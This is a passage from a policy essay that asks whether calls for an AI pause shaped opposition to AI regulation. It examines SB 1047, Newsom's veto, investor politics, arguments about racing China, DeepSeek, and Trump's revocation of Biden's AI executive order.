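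Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning free online, made the fullest case against licensing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who required that guarantee would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, while employees of a few companies kept access to the full model. If AI became as powerful as supporters of licensing feared, he thought, those companies might become more powerful than any state, and everyone else would have a strong reason to steal their models or take over the organizations that controlled them.

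Howard wanted rules on how people use AI in medicine and other risky settings, liability for those who cause harm, and a duty to disclose when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. But he objected to regulating the training of models, because a model that nobody uses "cannot cause harm".

That last claim conflicts with the rest of his essay. Howard stressed that model weights are easy to copy and that thieves, blackmailers and governments would try to get them. If he is right, training a dangerous model creates a risk before the developer releases it, and that risk is the main reason for regulating development. His argument about concentrated power is stronger, because it holds even if the risks are as great as supporters of licensing believed.

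Howard was also among the few serious critics to use Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes in an argument about licences. He thought limits on computing power would fail unless they covered every machine, since people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model. He concluded that bombing data centres and watching all the world's computers was "the only way to ensure" compliance with the white paper's proposals. This overstates the difficulty, because the largest training runs in 2023 needed thousands of processors in buildings with very fast connections between them, and a regulator could have found most of those without inspecting home computers. But Howard's central argument was about concentrated power and didn't depend on this claim.

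### The reporting on effective altruists

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of fellows with AI expertise whom it had placed in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna support causes that effective altruists favour. Politico suggested that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and to rules that would suit the leading AI laboratories. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that also received money from Open Philanthropy, had helped the White House write parts of Biden's executive order on AI.

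Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme supplied technical knowledge the government lacked and did not steer fellows towards particular policies. RAND defended its independence from its donors. Outside groups have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, and Politico itself reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were funding AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, complained that the same reporter treated industry lobbying as "business as usual" and philanthropy as weird and possibly sinister.

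The complaint is partly fair, although the sums were not trivial. According to Landau-Taylor's hostile essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for AI governance in 2023 and gave AI policy organisations about $15 million in 2024. Either figure is several times what Andreessen Horowitz reported spending on federal lobbying. The figures are not directly comparable, because grants pay for research and salaries, while lobbying reports leave out most of what companies spend on influence. Still, investors had good reason to believe they faced a rich and organised opponent.

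After the reporting, opponents of regulation could present a testing rule as the project of one billionaire's philanthropic circle, whatever the rule required. This line of attack had little to do with a pause. The reporting also fit Andreessen's claim that sincere reformers end up serving companies that want protection from competitors.

### What happened to SB 1047

The largest American fight over frontier AI in 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearings, lists three outside sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which was mainly worried that a few companies controlled the market for computing power.

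The version the committee considered in April would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to others with similar abilities. Before training one, a developer would have to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone kill many people with a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. If it could not, it would have to protect the model from theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would certify their findings to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A first violation could cost a company up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding wages, and a later one up to 30 percent. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train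 such a model.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024) told its members that the requirements were "confusing and infeasible" and that AI safety was a federal matter. In its submission, the coalition came close to calling the bill a pause. The coalition argued that developers have to train a model to test it, but could not train one until they had shown it to be safe, so the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and would protect the largest companies by discouraging new models.

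The committee's staff replied that the bill required a developer only to consider whether it could rule out dangers in advance. A developer that couldn't do so could still train the model with safeguards. The reply answers the claim about an automatic halt, but it barely addresses the clause that forbade training while an unreasonable risk remained. That clause was a conditional halt, and a company could reasonably worry about who would decide which risks were unreasonable. The bill's author promised to make the definitions clearer.

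Open-weight developers had the most specific objection. The April version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down every copy and modified version of a model, on anyone's computer, which no company that publishes its weights could promise. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a letter from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, telling lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

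The legislature changed the bill a great deal before passing it at the end of August. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a new model is covered only if it exceeds the computing threshold and costs more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computation would not gradually bring small companies under the law. A company that modifies a covered model has a developer's duties only if it spends more than $10 million and uses a large amount of computation. The shutdown duty covers only copies the developer controls. The bill no longer bans developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk remains. Instead, it bans them from releasing such a model or using it for anything beyond training and testing. The bill also requires yearly independent audits from 2026. The Future of Life Institute had argued for outside audits in April.

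Those amendments offer a rough test of whether fear of a halt was the main reason for opposing SB 1047. If it was, the opposition should have weakened when the clause closest to a halt was removed. Some of it did. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Anthropic and Elon Musk gave cautious support. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, wrote that academics who favoured open models and smaller companies had mostly kept up their opposition despite substantial concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew one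 another and knew which arguments worked.

However, the legislature kept some provisions that companies disliked. Developers still had to test whether modified copies of their models could cause a catastrophe, and the state attorney general could still sue them. Meta therefore had a plausible reason to keep objecting that had nothing to do with a halt. The experiment suggests that liability and duties concerning open models mattered more to most opponents than the threat to training, though some may also have feared where the law might lead.

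### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the simplest uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do and updated as the technology changed. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

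Newsom's argument about size closely resembles the business coalition's claim in April that the threshold ignored small but dangerous models and burdened large but responsible ones. That doesn't prove the lobbyists persuaded him, since the point is obvious. Newsom also rejected the accelerationists' position. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous thirty days. He asked Li and other researchers to help design a better approach.

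After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener said in a statement that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He also complained that Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had exaggerated its demands, which he summarised as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it".

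Wiener has a point about the veto message. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to regulate both, which Newsom did not propose. Newsom's preference for regulating particular uses is more coherent. Howard had taken the same position a year earlier, and neither man had to fear a pause to hold it.

### Did opponents connect the bill with the pause?

The bill's opponents had ample opportunity to link it to calls for a pause. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill, and the committee's staff quoted the pause letter at length as a reason for regulating, including its request for a government moratorium. Opponents could have pointed out that the state was citing a call to stop AI in support of a law that supposedly let AI continue.

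In the statements the committee quoted, opponents didn't mention the letter or effective altruism, and neither did Newsom. The business groups wrote about vague definitions, conflicting state and federal rules, and costs without matching gains in safety. So in writing to officials, opponents made the same objections that businesses make to most new regulation.

They were less restrained online. Yann LeCun wrote on X that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by deluded think tanks. Pirate Wires, a publication popular with technology founders, accused Dan Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and he gave up his shares. These attacks concerned the sponsors' beliefs and money. Leicht thought the label "decel" would be hard to shake off in Europe. In Leicht's view, California's campaigners ran a similar risk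 when the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, because opponents could easily say the union wanted to slow AI to protect its members' jobs. In January 2025, Landau-Taylor described regulation and "Pause AI" as two forms of the same effort to slow research, and said that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy were increasingly involved in writing state laws.

A full public argument that the bill's backers really wanted a halt thus came four months after the veto. Others surely made it earlier in private or on social media. But if fear of a pause had been the driving force in California, it would probably appear in the letters meant to win votes.

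### Little Tech and the Trump endorsement

Andreessen Horowitz was already becoming politically active before SB 1047 was introduced. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz wrote that the firm would support any candidate who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose any who wanted to choke it off. He named AI, cryptocurrency and biotechnology among the fields at stake.

Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen set out their political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024. "Little Tech" was their name for start-ups, as opposed to large companies like Google and Microsoft. They argued that American power depended on new technology companies, that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to these companies, and that large companies used regulation to keep them out. They objected to regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency, signs that agencies would treat AI the same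 way, limits on selling start-ups to larger companies, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. They promised to judge politicians on these issues alone, whatever their party.

On 16 July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said on a podcast that they would support Trump. Andreessen said the final straw was the White House's proposed minimum tax of 25 percent on the income of people worth more than $100 million, which would count increases in the value of unsold assets as income. A founder whose shares had risen by $1 billion on paper could owe up to $250 million without having received any money. Andreessen said this would make start-ups implausible. He exaggerated, because the Treasury's proposal would have let people whose wealth was mostly in assets they couldn't easily sell postpone much of the tax for a charge. But the threat to his business was specific, and it would have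 existed without AI.

Cryptocurrency was an even older grievance. The firm had raised billions of dollars for crypto investments, and its partners believed that the Securities and Exchange Commission was trying to destroy the industry through lawsuits. Along with the companies Coinbase and Ripple, it was one of the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent heavily in the 2024 campaign against politicians it considered hostile to crypto. The firm developed its approach to political spending in crypto and later applied it to AI, which suggests that it didn't need calls for a pause to start spending on politics.

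AI was also on the founders' list. They objected to Biden's executive order, which Trump had promised to cancel, and especially to a government that seemed to favour the largest companies. After the election Andreessen gave a more dramatic account, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had said in meetings that spring that the government would control AI, that only two or three large companies would be allowed to build it, and that he shouldn't bother funding AI start-ups. He said they had compared this to how the state classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

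Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, later disputed that this was the administration's policy. No public record of the meetings confirms either account, and Andreessen was explaining a choice he had already made to an audience likely to approve of it. But even if he reported the conversation accurately, the officials expected a few large companies to keep building AI under government supervision and were not proposing to stop it. Andreessen feared exclusion, the danger Howard had described in 2023.

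Personal loyalties and other issues also complicated the endorsement. In October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would give money in support of Kamala Harris, an old friend, though he continued to criticise the Biden administration's technology policy. Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump, three days before Andreessen and Horowitz's, is even harder to explain as a backlash, because Musk signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047.

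The calls for a pause may have had an indirect influence. The letter and the extinction statement helped Wiener's supporters justify SB 1047, and the fight over the bill united researchers, start-ups and investors in a coalition that outlasted the veto. Some of those people would not have organised if the warnings of 2023 had never reached Sacramento. But they organised against moderate regulation rather than a pause, and crypto and tax policy had already given the investors with the most money reasons to enter politics. Fear of a pause gave these investors a few arguments and probably some allies, but there is little sign that it brought them into politics.

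## Did calls for a pause strengthen the argument about racing China?

Investors' complaints about licences and taxes mattered mostly to other investors. The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China had a much wider audience, including military officials and members of both parties in Congress, and it gave people with no money in AI a reason to reject a pause. But the argument was familiar in Washington well before March 2023, and the government had already based policy on it.

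### What officials believed before the letter

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the think tank CNAS welcomed the commission's final report of 1 March 2021 as the start of a national technology strategy. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, which they already considered its peer in many areas of AI. They asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. In 2021, then, racing China was mainly an argument for the government to do more.

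The commission also rejected the treaty that campaigners wanted against fully autonomous weapons, using an argument that opponents of the pause would later repeat. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commissioners argued that a treaty would deprive America and its allies of useful weapons without restraining their enemies, because promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Yet NSCAI also wanted both countries to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies. The commissioners seem to have trusted agreements with China more when America had little to give up.

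Under Joe Biden, staying ahead became official policy. In a speech on 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the government used to be content with a lead of a couple of generations in key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Less than a month later, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) described the rules as an attempt to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. The rules could also reach foreign manufacturers because, as *United States Announces Export Controls* explains, all high-end chips have some connection to the United States.

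When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, the US government was already trying to slow frontier AI with export controls, but only in China. An American pause would have lost some of the time that the controls were meant to gain. Officials who had worked on the controls had good reason to reject a pause, whoever proposed it.

Companies had also used China to argue against restrictions at home. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Mark Zuckerberg's prepared talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

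### How officials and executives answered the letter

On 6 April 2023, nine days after the letter became public, Schmidt told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reported that Schmidt also thought people might be understating the dangers and that large models were behaving in ways nobody understood. But he expected any government response to be clumsy, so he wanted the companies to agree on guardrails themselves.

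Later that month Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised the letter at a Senate hearing on military uses of AI. TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S* quotes him as saying "the greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead". Josh Lospinoso, who runs a cybersecurity company, agreed and added that America would lose its influence over ethics and norms if it stopped. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and a former member of Schmidt's commission, doubted that anyone knew how to use the six months. According to Defense Daily, he told Rounds that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. He preferred the chip controls, which could at least delay China.

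Matheny used China to argue against a pause, but he supported moderate regulation. At the same hearing, he asked the government to make companies report large computing clusters and models above a certain size.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, argued against a pause at a conference in Baltimore on 3 May. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) reported that he said, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reported that he also suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that America would lose its lead if it stopped for six months. He also said he was "scared to death" that people would trust chatbots too much. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO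 Sherman says* (2023) reported that Sherman repeated his argument in St. Louis on 24 May and remarked that he had made it elsewhere.

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, had a more obvious commercial interest in the answer. In a BBC radio interview that The News International's *Palantir chief opposes letter to pause development of AI* (2023) dates to 8 June, he said that only people with "no products" wanted a pause. According to the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*, he then asked, "do we stay ahead or do we cede the lead?" He was more careful in a July essay for the *New York Times*. Fortune (2023) reported that he called worries about AI's dangers "not unjustified" but thought that development should continue because an arms race had already begun.

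Some people who had publicly warned of catastrophe made the same argument. Abiri records that in July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signatory of the extinction statement, told senators that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

The letter clearly prompted most of these statements. Sherman probably would not have told a conference that America must not stop if nobody had suggested stopping. But the speakers used the China argument against a pause, and several of them wanted safeguards. The letter could have helped defeat moderate regulation only if someone extended that argument to ordinary rules.

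At a Senate hearing in 2023, a leading technology trade group warned that excessive regulation would help "authoritarian nations". Two years later Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who wanted to stop states from regulating AI, said that America would beat China by innovating, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Cruz used Europe as the example to avoid, as did the lobbyists who urged Congress not to copy the EU's AI Act, although the pause letter would have been easier to attack.

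### The argument and the replies to it

The case against a pause has four steps, and its opponents have an answer to each.

The argument about racing China starts from the fact that an American moratorium would stop American laboratories whatever other countries did. But the Future of Life Institute had asked for a verifiable pause covering every key actor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had insisted on a worldwide agreement. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) report in *The Stories We Govern By* that Yudkowsky's institute still wants an internationally coordinated halt and an "off switch". The objection that China won't stop therefore applies to a unilateral pause, which neither had quite proposed. The Future of Life Institute had left itself open to the objection, though, by asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, since a government can only stop the companies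 within its reach.

A wider pause would depend on verification. Supporters point out that the largest training runs are hard to hide, so inspectors could in principle find the data centres, count the chips and check what they were running. The chip controls that Matheny praised also depend on governments being able to track advanced chips. But export controls apply to sales by a few companies, mostly in America and allied countries. A treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres and American ones, including those that do military work. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting that.

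The second step in the argument is that China would not obey a pause. Beijing's public statements give this some support. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and Abiri reads China's position on global AI governance as a refusal to accept enforceable limits on its progress. But Chinese regulators do restrain their own companies. Their 2023 draft rules for generative AI required a licence before any service could launch. The final version dropped that requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. The government seems willing to accept rules that protect the party's control but to loosen rules that slow its industry. Supporters of a pause reply that China's leaders have as much to fear from an uncontrollable system as America's do, and that nobody has tested them with a serious offer. That is a good reason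 to make an offer, but it doesn't show that America should stop before China agrees.

The third step is that the leader would lose its lead. The Institute thought six months too short for that, and Martell thought it long enough. Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri uses, reports scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap shrank by 7.6 points in thirteen months, or about 3.5 points every six months. At that rate, a six-month pause would have let China gain less than half of America's lead at the start of 2024, but about twice America's lead a year later.

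The effect of a pause could be larger or smaller. American companies were still improving their models during those thirteen months, so the gap would have closed faster if they had stopped. But Chinese companies that followed American work closely would have had less new work to follow.

In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, the policy analyst Anton Leicht said that America's lead over China came from its much better supply of chips. During a pause of several years, China could learn to make advanced chips itself, and the race would restart without America's main advantage. Leicht called a pause on frontier AI alone "an asymmetric treaty" because it would restrict one of the few things America does much better than China. A fair treaty would also have to limit China's chip industry, and he thought that verifying this would be extraordinarily difficult. This objection to a long pause applies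 even if its supporters are right about data centres.

The last step in the argument is that losing the lead would be worse than the danger a pause might prevent. Suppose a pause cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raised the chance of Chinese dominance by twenty. The pause would be worth it only if the catastrophe were more than twenty times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who expects human extinction will say it obviously is. Rounds or Karp would probably dispute the one percentage point, and if a pause did nothing for safety, no comparison of harms could justify it. Matheny's doubt about what anyone would do with the six months may therefore be the most serious objection raised at the Senate hearing, because it would apply even if China paused too.

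### What DeepSeek changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading American model. Abiri puts its training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American rivals, but says the full cost of development was probably much higher. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which are subject to American export restrictions.

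Until then, opponents of a pause had warned that China would catch up if America stopped. Now a Chinese company seemed to have nearly caught up while America was going as fast as it could. This weakened the Institute's claim that other countries could not close the gap in six months. It also made a cap on computing power look less reliable, because a developer who needs less computing power can stay under it.

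The release also created a problem for those who wanted to race, because racing gains little time if a rival can match the leader within months and on worse chips. Some people concluded that the export controls had failed or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, while others wanted America to go faster. The second response was the useful one for opponents of regulation, and it matched what companies were already saying. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a television interviewer in December 2024, a month before the release, that America had to lead because its adversaries would use AI. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The company also argued that state AI laws could weaken national security.

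DeepSeek looks more important than the pause letter as a cause of the 2025 turn against regulation. The letter was almost two years old and no government had acted on it, whereas DeepSeek had just released a product that anyone could try. DeepSeek also influenced people who had never heard of the letter. Cruz and OpenAI would have had nearly as strong an argument if nobody had ever called for a pause. Without DeepSeek, they could still have cited China, but they would have been describing a threat that few voters had seen.

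DeepSeek can't explain everything that happened that year, because Donald Trump had promised during his campaign, before DeepSeek's model appeared, to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. The release may have had more influence on later decisions, including Vice President JD Vance's warning about both regulation and authoritarian rivals in Paris that February. A monthly count of how often members of Congress cited China as a reason not to regulate AI could show whether the number jumped after the letter or after DeepSeek. Without such a count, the comparison rests on timing and on what people said.

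### Does the race justify dropping safety rules?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He dates the belief to 2022, before the letter, and thinks it persists because companies dislike oversight and politicians like simple stories. He accepts that AI matters to national security and asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. He argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow developers considerably, and arriving first brings more security than the rules would have provided.

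Abiri's evidence that leads don't last is the most detailed. Besides the Chatbot Arena figures, he cites two standard tests on which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank during 2024, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on one and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the other. It shrank even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers and countries.

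The test results may exaggerate how close the countries were. When the best models answer almost everything on a test correctly, their scores bunch together even if one is much better at harder work. More than a year after Abiri's figures end, Leicht still described America as far ahead. But if America's lead comes from chips, as he thinks, a reporting rule for developers would hardly threaten it.

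Abiri's claim that rules do little harm to innovation has weaker support. He says that companies find clear rules easier to plan around, but he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns pollution. Finally, he argues that rival countries soon obtain the same dangerous abilities, so a country that drops its safeguards helps to spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is persuasive if abilities spread as fast as he believes, but a country whose lead lasts for years might use the time to build defences.

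This does little to help the case for a pause. Abiri answers the race argument by saying that well-designed rules need not slow anyone down, but a pause is meant to slow developers. Supporters of a reporting duty can accept nearly everything Sherman said and still want the duty.

### The talks of autumn 2026

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

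Schmidt's commission had recommended regular talks of this kind in 2021, in the same report in which it told the government to win the race, so the talks don't mean that Washington has given up the argument. They make it harder to claim that Beijing will not discuss the dangers of AI at all, which helps anyone who wants to propose a treaty. But a channel for reporting incidents does not limit training or let anyone inspect a data centre, so it doesn't answer Matheny's objection about verification. Four days after the announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

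Before the summit, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, predicted that cooperation would mean each country working on safety separately and perhaps sharing what it learned. He thought a grand bargain very unlikely. Leicht saw some promise in a modest, coordinated slowdown that moved some computing power away from training. If the talks produced such a slowdown, opponents could no longer say that it would bind only one side, but they could still dispute whether China was complying.

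The call for a pause helped people who wanted to race China, mainly by giving them an easy proposal to oppose. Their argument is strongest against one country pausing alone, and much weaker against a duty to report test results. In 2023 the call let officials such as Sherman make their case without discussing any particular regulation. But Schmidt, Sullivan and the companies were making the argument before the pause letter, and by 2025 people making it were citing DeepSeek, Europe and the states. There is little evidence that the letter made them more willing to use the argument against ordinary rules.

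## Why did Trump revoke Biden's executive order on AI?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 because he had promised to, and he and his party cited censorship, left-wing bias and the burden on business as reasons. They never mention a pause in their official texts on the subject. The order still matters to the backlash claim because it was the closest thing to moderate regulation of frontier AI that the federal government had adopted, and some of its opponents used the argument about China against it.

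### What the order required

Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It ran to 111 pages, according to FedScoop. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and only a small part bound AI developers directly. According to the White House summary published in The Markup (2023), companies had to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do something dangerous. The requirements applied to models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents broad powers over private companies.

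Biden's order did not pause AI development. Companies could keep training after notifying the government, and no official gained the power to block a release, however bad the test results were. Besides a pause, the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for ordinary measures such as government tracking of highly capable systems, and the order's reporting requirement did roughly that.

The order's instructions to agencies covered much more than frontier AI. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 they had produced guidance on the government's own use of AI in decisions such as who receives benefits, and a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. Kamala Harris took a similarly broad view when she presented the order at the British summit two days after Biden signed it. According to Fortune (2024), she asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty AI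 system was not "existential" for the patient. A politician could therefore dislike the order for its civil-rights provisions without having an opinion on training runs.

### From a rally to a party platform

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it, and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, "on day one". According to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023), he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. He spent about a minute of the 77-minute speech on the subject.

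Trump's only stated reason for revoking the order was censorship. He had just accused the Democrats of wanting to control people's speech, social media, cars and dishwashers, and he presented the AI order as another example. But *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, points out that nothing in the order restricted free speech. Trump did not mention safety tests or computing power, the issues the AI companies' lobbyists cared about.

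By July 2024 the Republican Party had added two more reasons. In its platform, it promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Trump did not complain in his Iowa speech that the order hindered innovation. Trade associations, think tanks and senators made that complaint in Washington during the seven months between the speech and the Republican platform, so they may well have influenced how the party justified the promise to revoke the order. They probably did not prompt the promise itself, which Trump made five weeks after Biden signed the order. If someone did persuade him in those weeks, he used none of their arguments in the speech.

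### Who pressed for repeal

The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, criticized the order on the day Biden signed it. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice vice president Carl Szabo called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme" that would expand the president's power over the economy. NetChoice also told The Washington Times (2023) that red tape could help competitors like China.

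The industry was less united than this suggests. Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to groups that welcomed the order (Axios, 2023). According to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, the US Chamber of Commerce liked the parts about attracting skilled workers and developing standards, and complained mostly that deadlines were short and agencies might exceed their powers.

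Opponents soon concentrated on the reporting duty. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a Politico report carried by AllSides, describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in January 2024, days before the first major deadlines. At a House hearing that spring, according to the House's published transcript, the opening speaker objected that Congress had never authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The speaker also complained that developers had to notify the government "if they are even considering developing new AI systems", and asked what this had to do with defence production. That is a serious legal question because the Act exists to secure critical goods in wartime or an emergency, and it would have been equally serious without the calls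 for a pause.

Free-market think tanks made many of the other arguments against the order. Huddleston (2024), of the Cato Institute, told the House that the order broke with Trump's first-term policy of removing barriers to innovation and would "lay the groundwork for likely regulation". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned of damage to America's competitive advantage and "geopolitical security", according to the House Oversight Committee.

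Huddleston's claim of a sharp break is disputed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, said much of Biden's standard-setting continued work Trump had begun. Trump's 2019 order had told agencies to protect civil liberties and privacy when they used AI. But his first-term orders did not compel companies to hand over test results, the requirement in Biden's order that critics most wanted to remove.

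In March 2024 Senator Ted Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm wrote an op-ed, "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, quotes their warning that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could "deny America global leadership in AI". JD Vance, then a senator and soon Trump's running mate, worried more about market concentration. He told a hearing in July 2024 that overregulation would entrench the largest technology companies.

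Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who endorsed Trump that month, had the most direct access to him. On the podcast explaining their support, Horowitz read out the platform's promise and said "that sounds like a good plan to me". He said they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Andreessen objected to the government's scrutiny of models above the computing threshold. He didn't want America to "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while "China lights up on this".

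Andreessen used the argument against a unilateral pause to attack a reporting duty that required only some paperwork from companies. His case would have been stronger if he thought the duty was a first step towards licences, which is roughly what Huddleston feared. His remark is the clearest sign that arguments about halting AI entered the fight against the order. But he was worried about China before there was any federal rule to oppose, and much of Washington was worried about China before the letter.

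Other technology executives had trouble saying what was wrong with the order. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale and went to Washington for Trump's inauguration, told the Associated Press that it was too long. He declined to name a harmful provision and said there were parts "we strongly agree with".

### The reasons Trump gave in January 2025

Trump kept his promise on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, by revoking the AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He gave no specific reason for revoking it. In the preamble he complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

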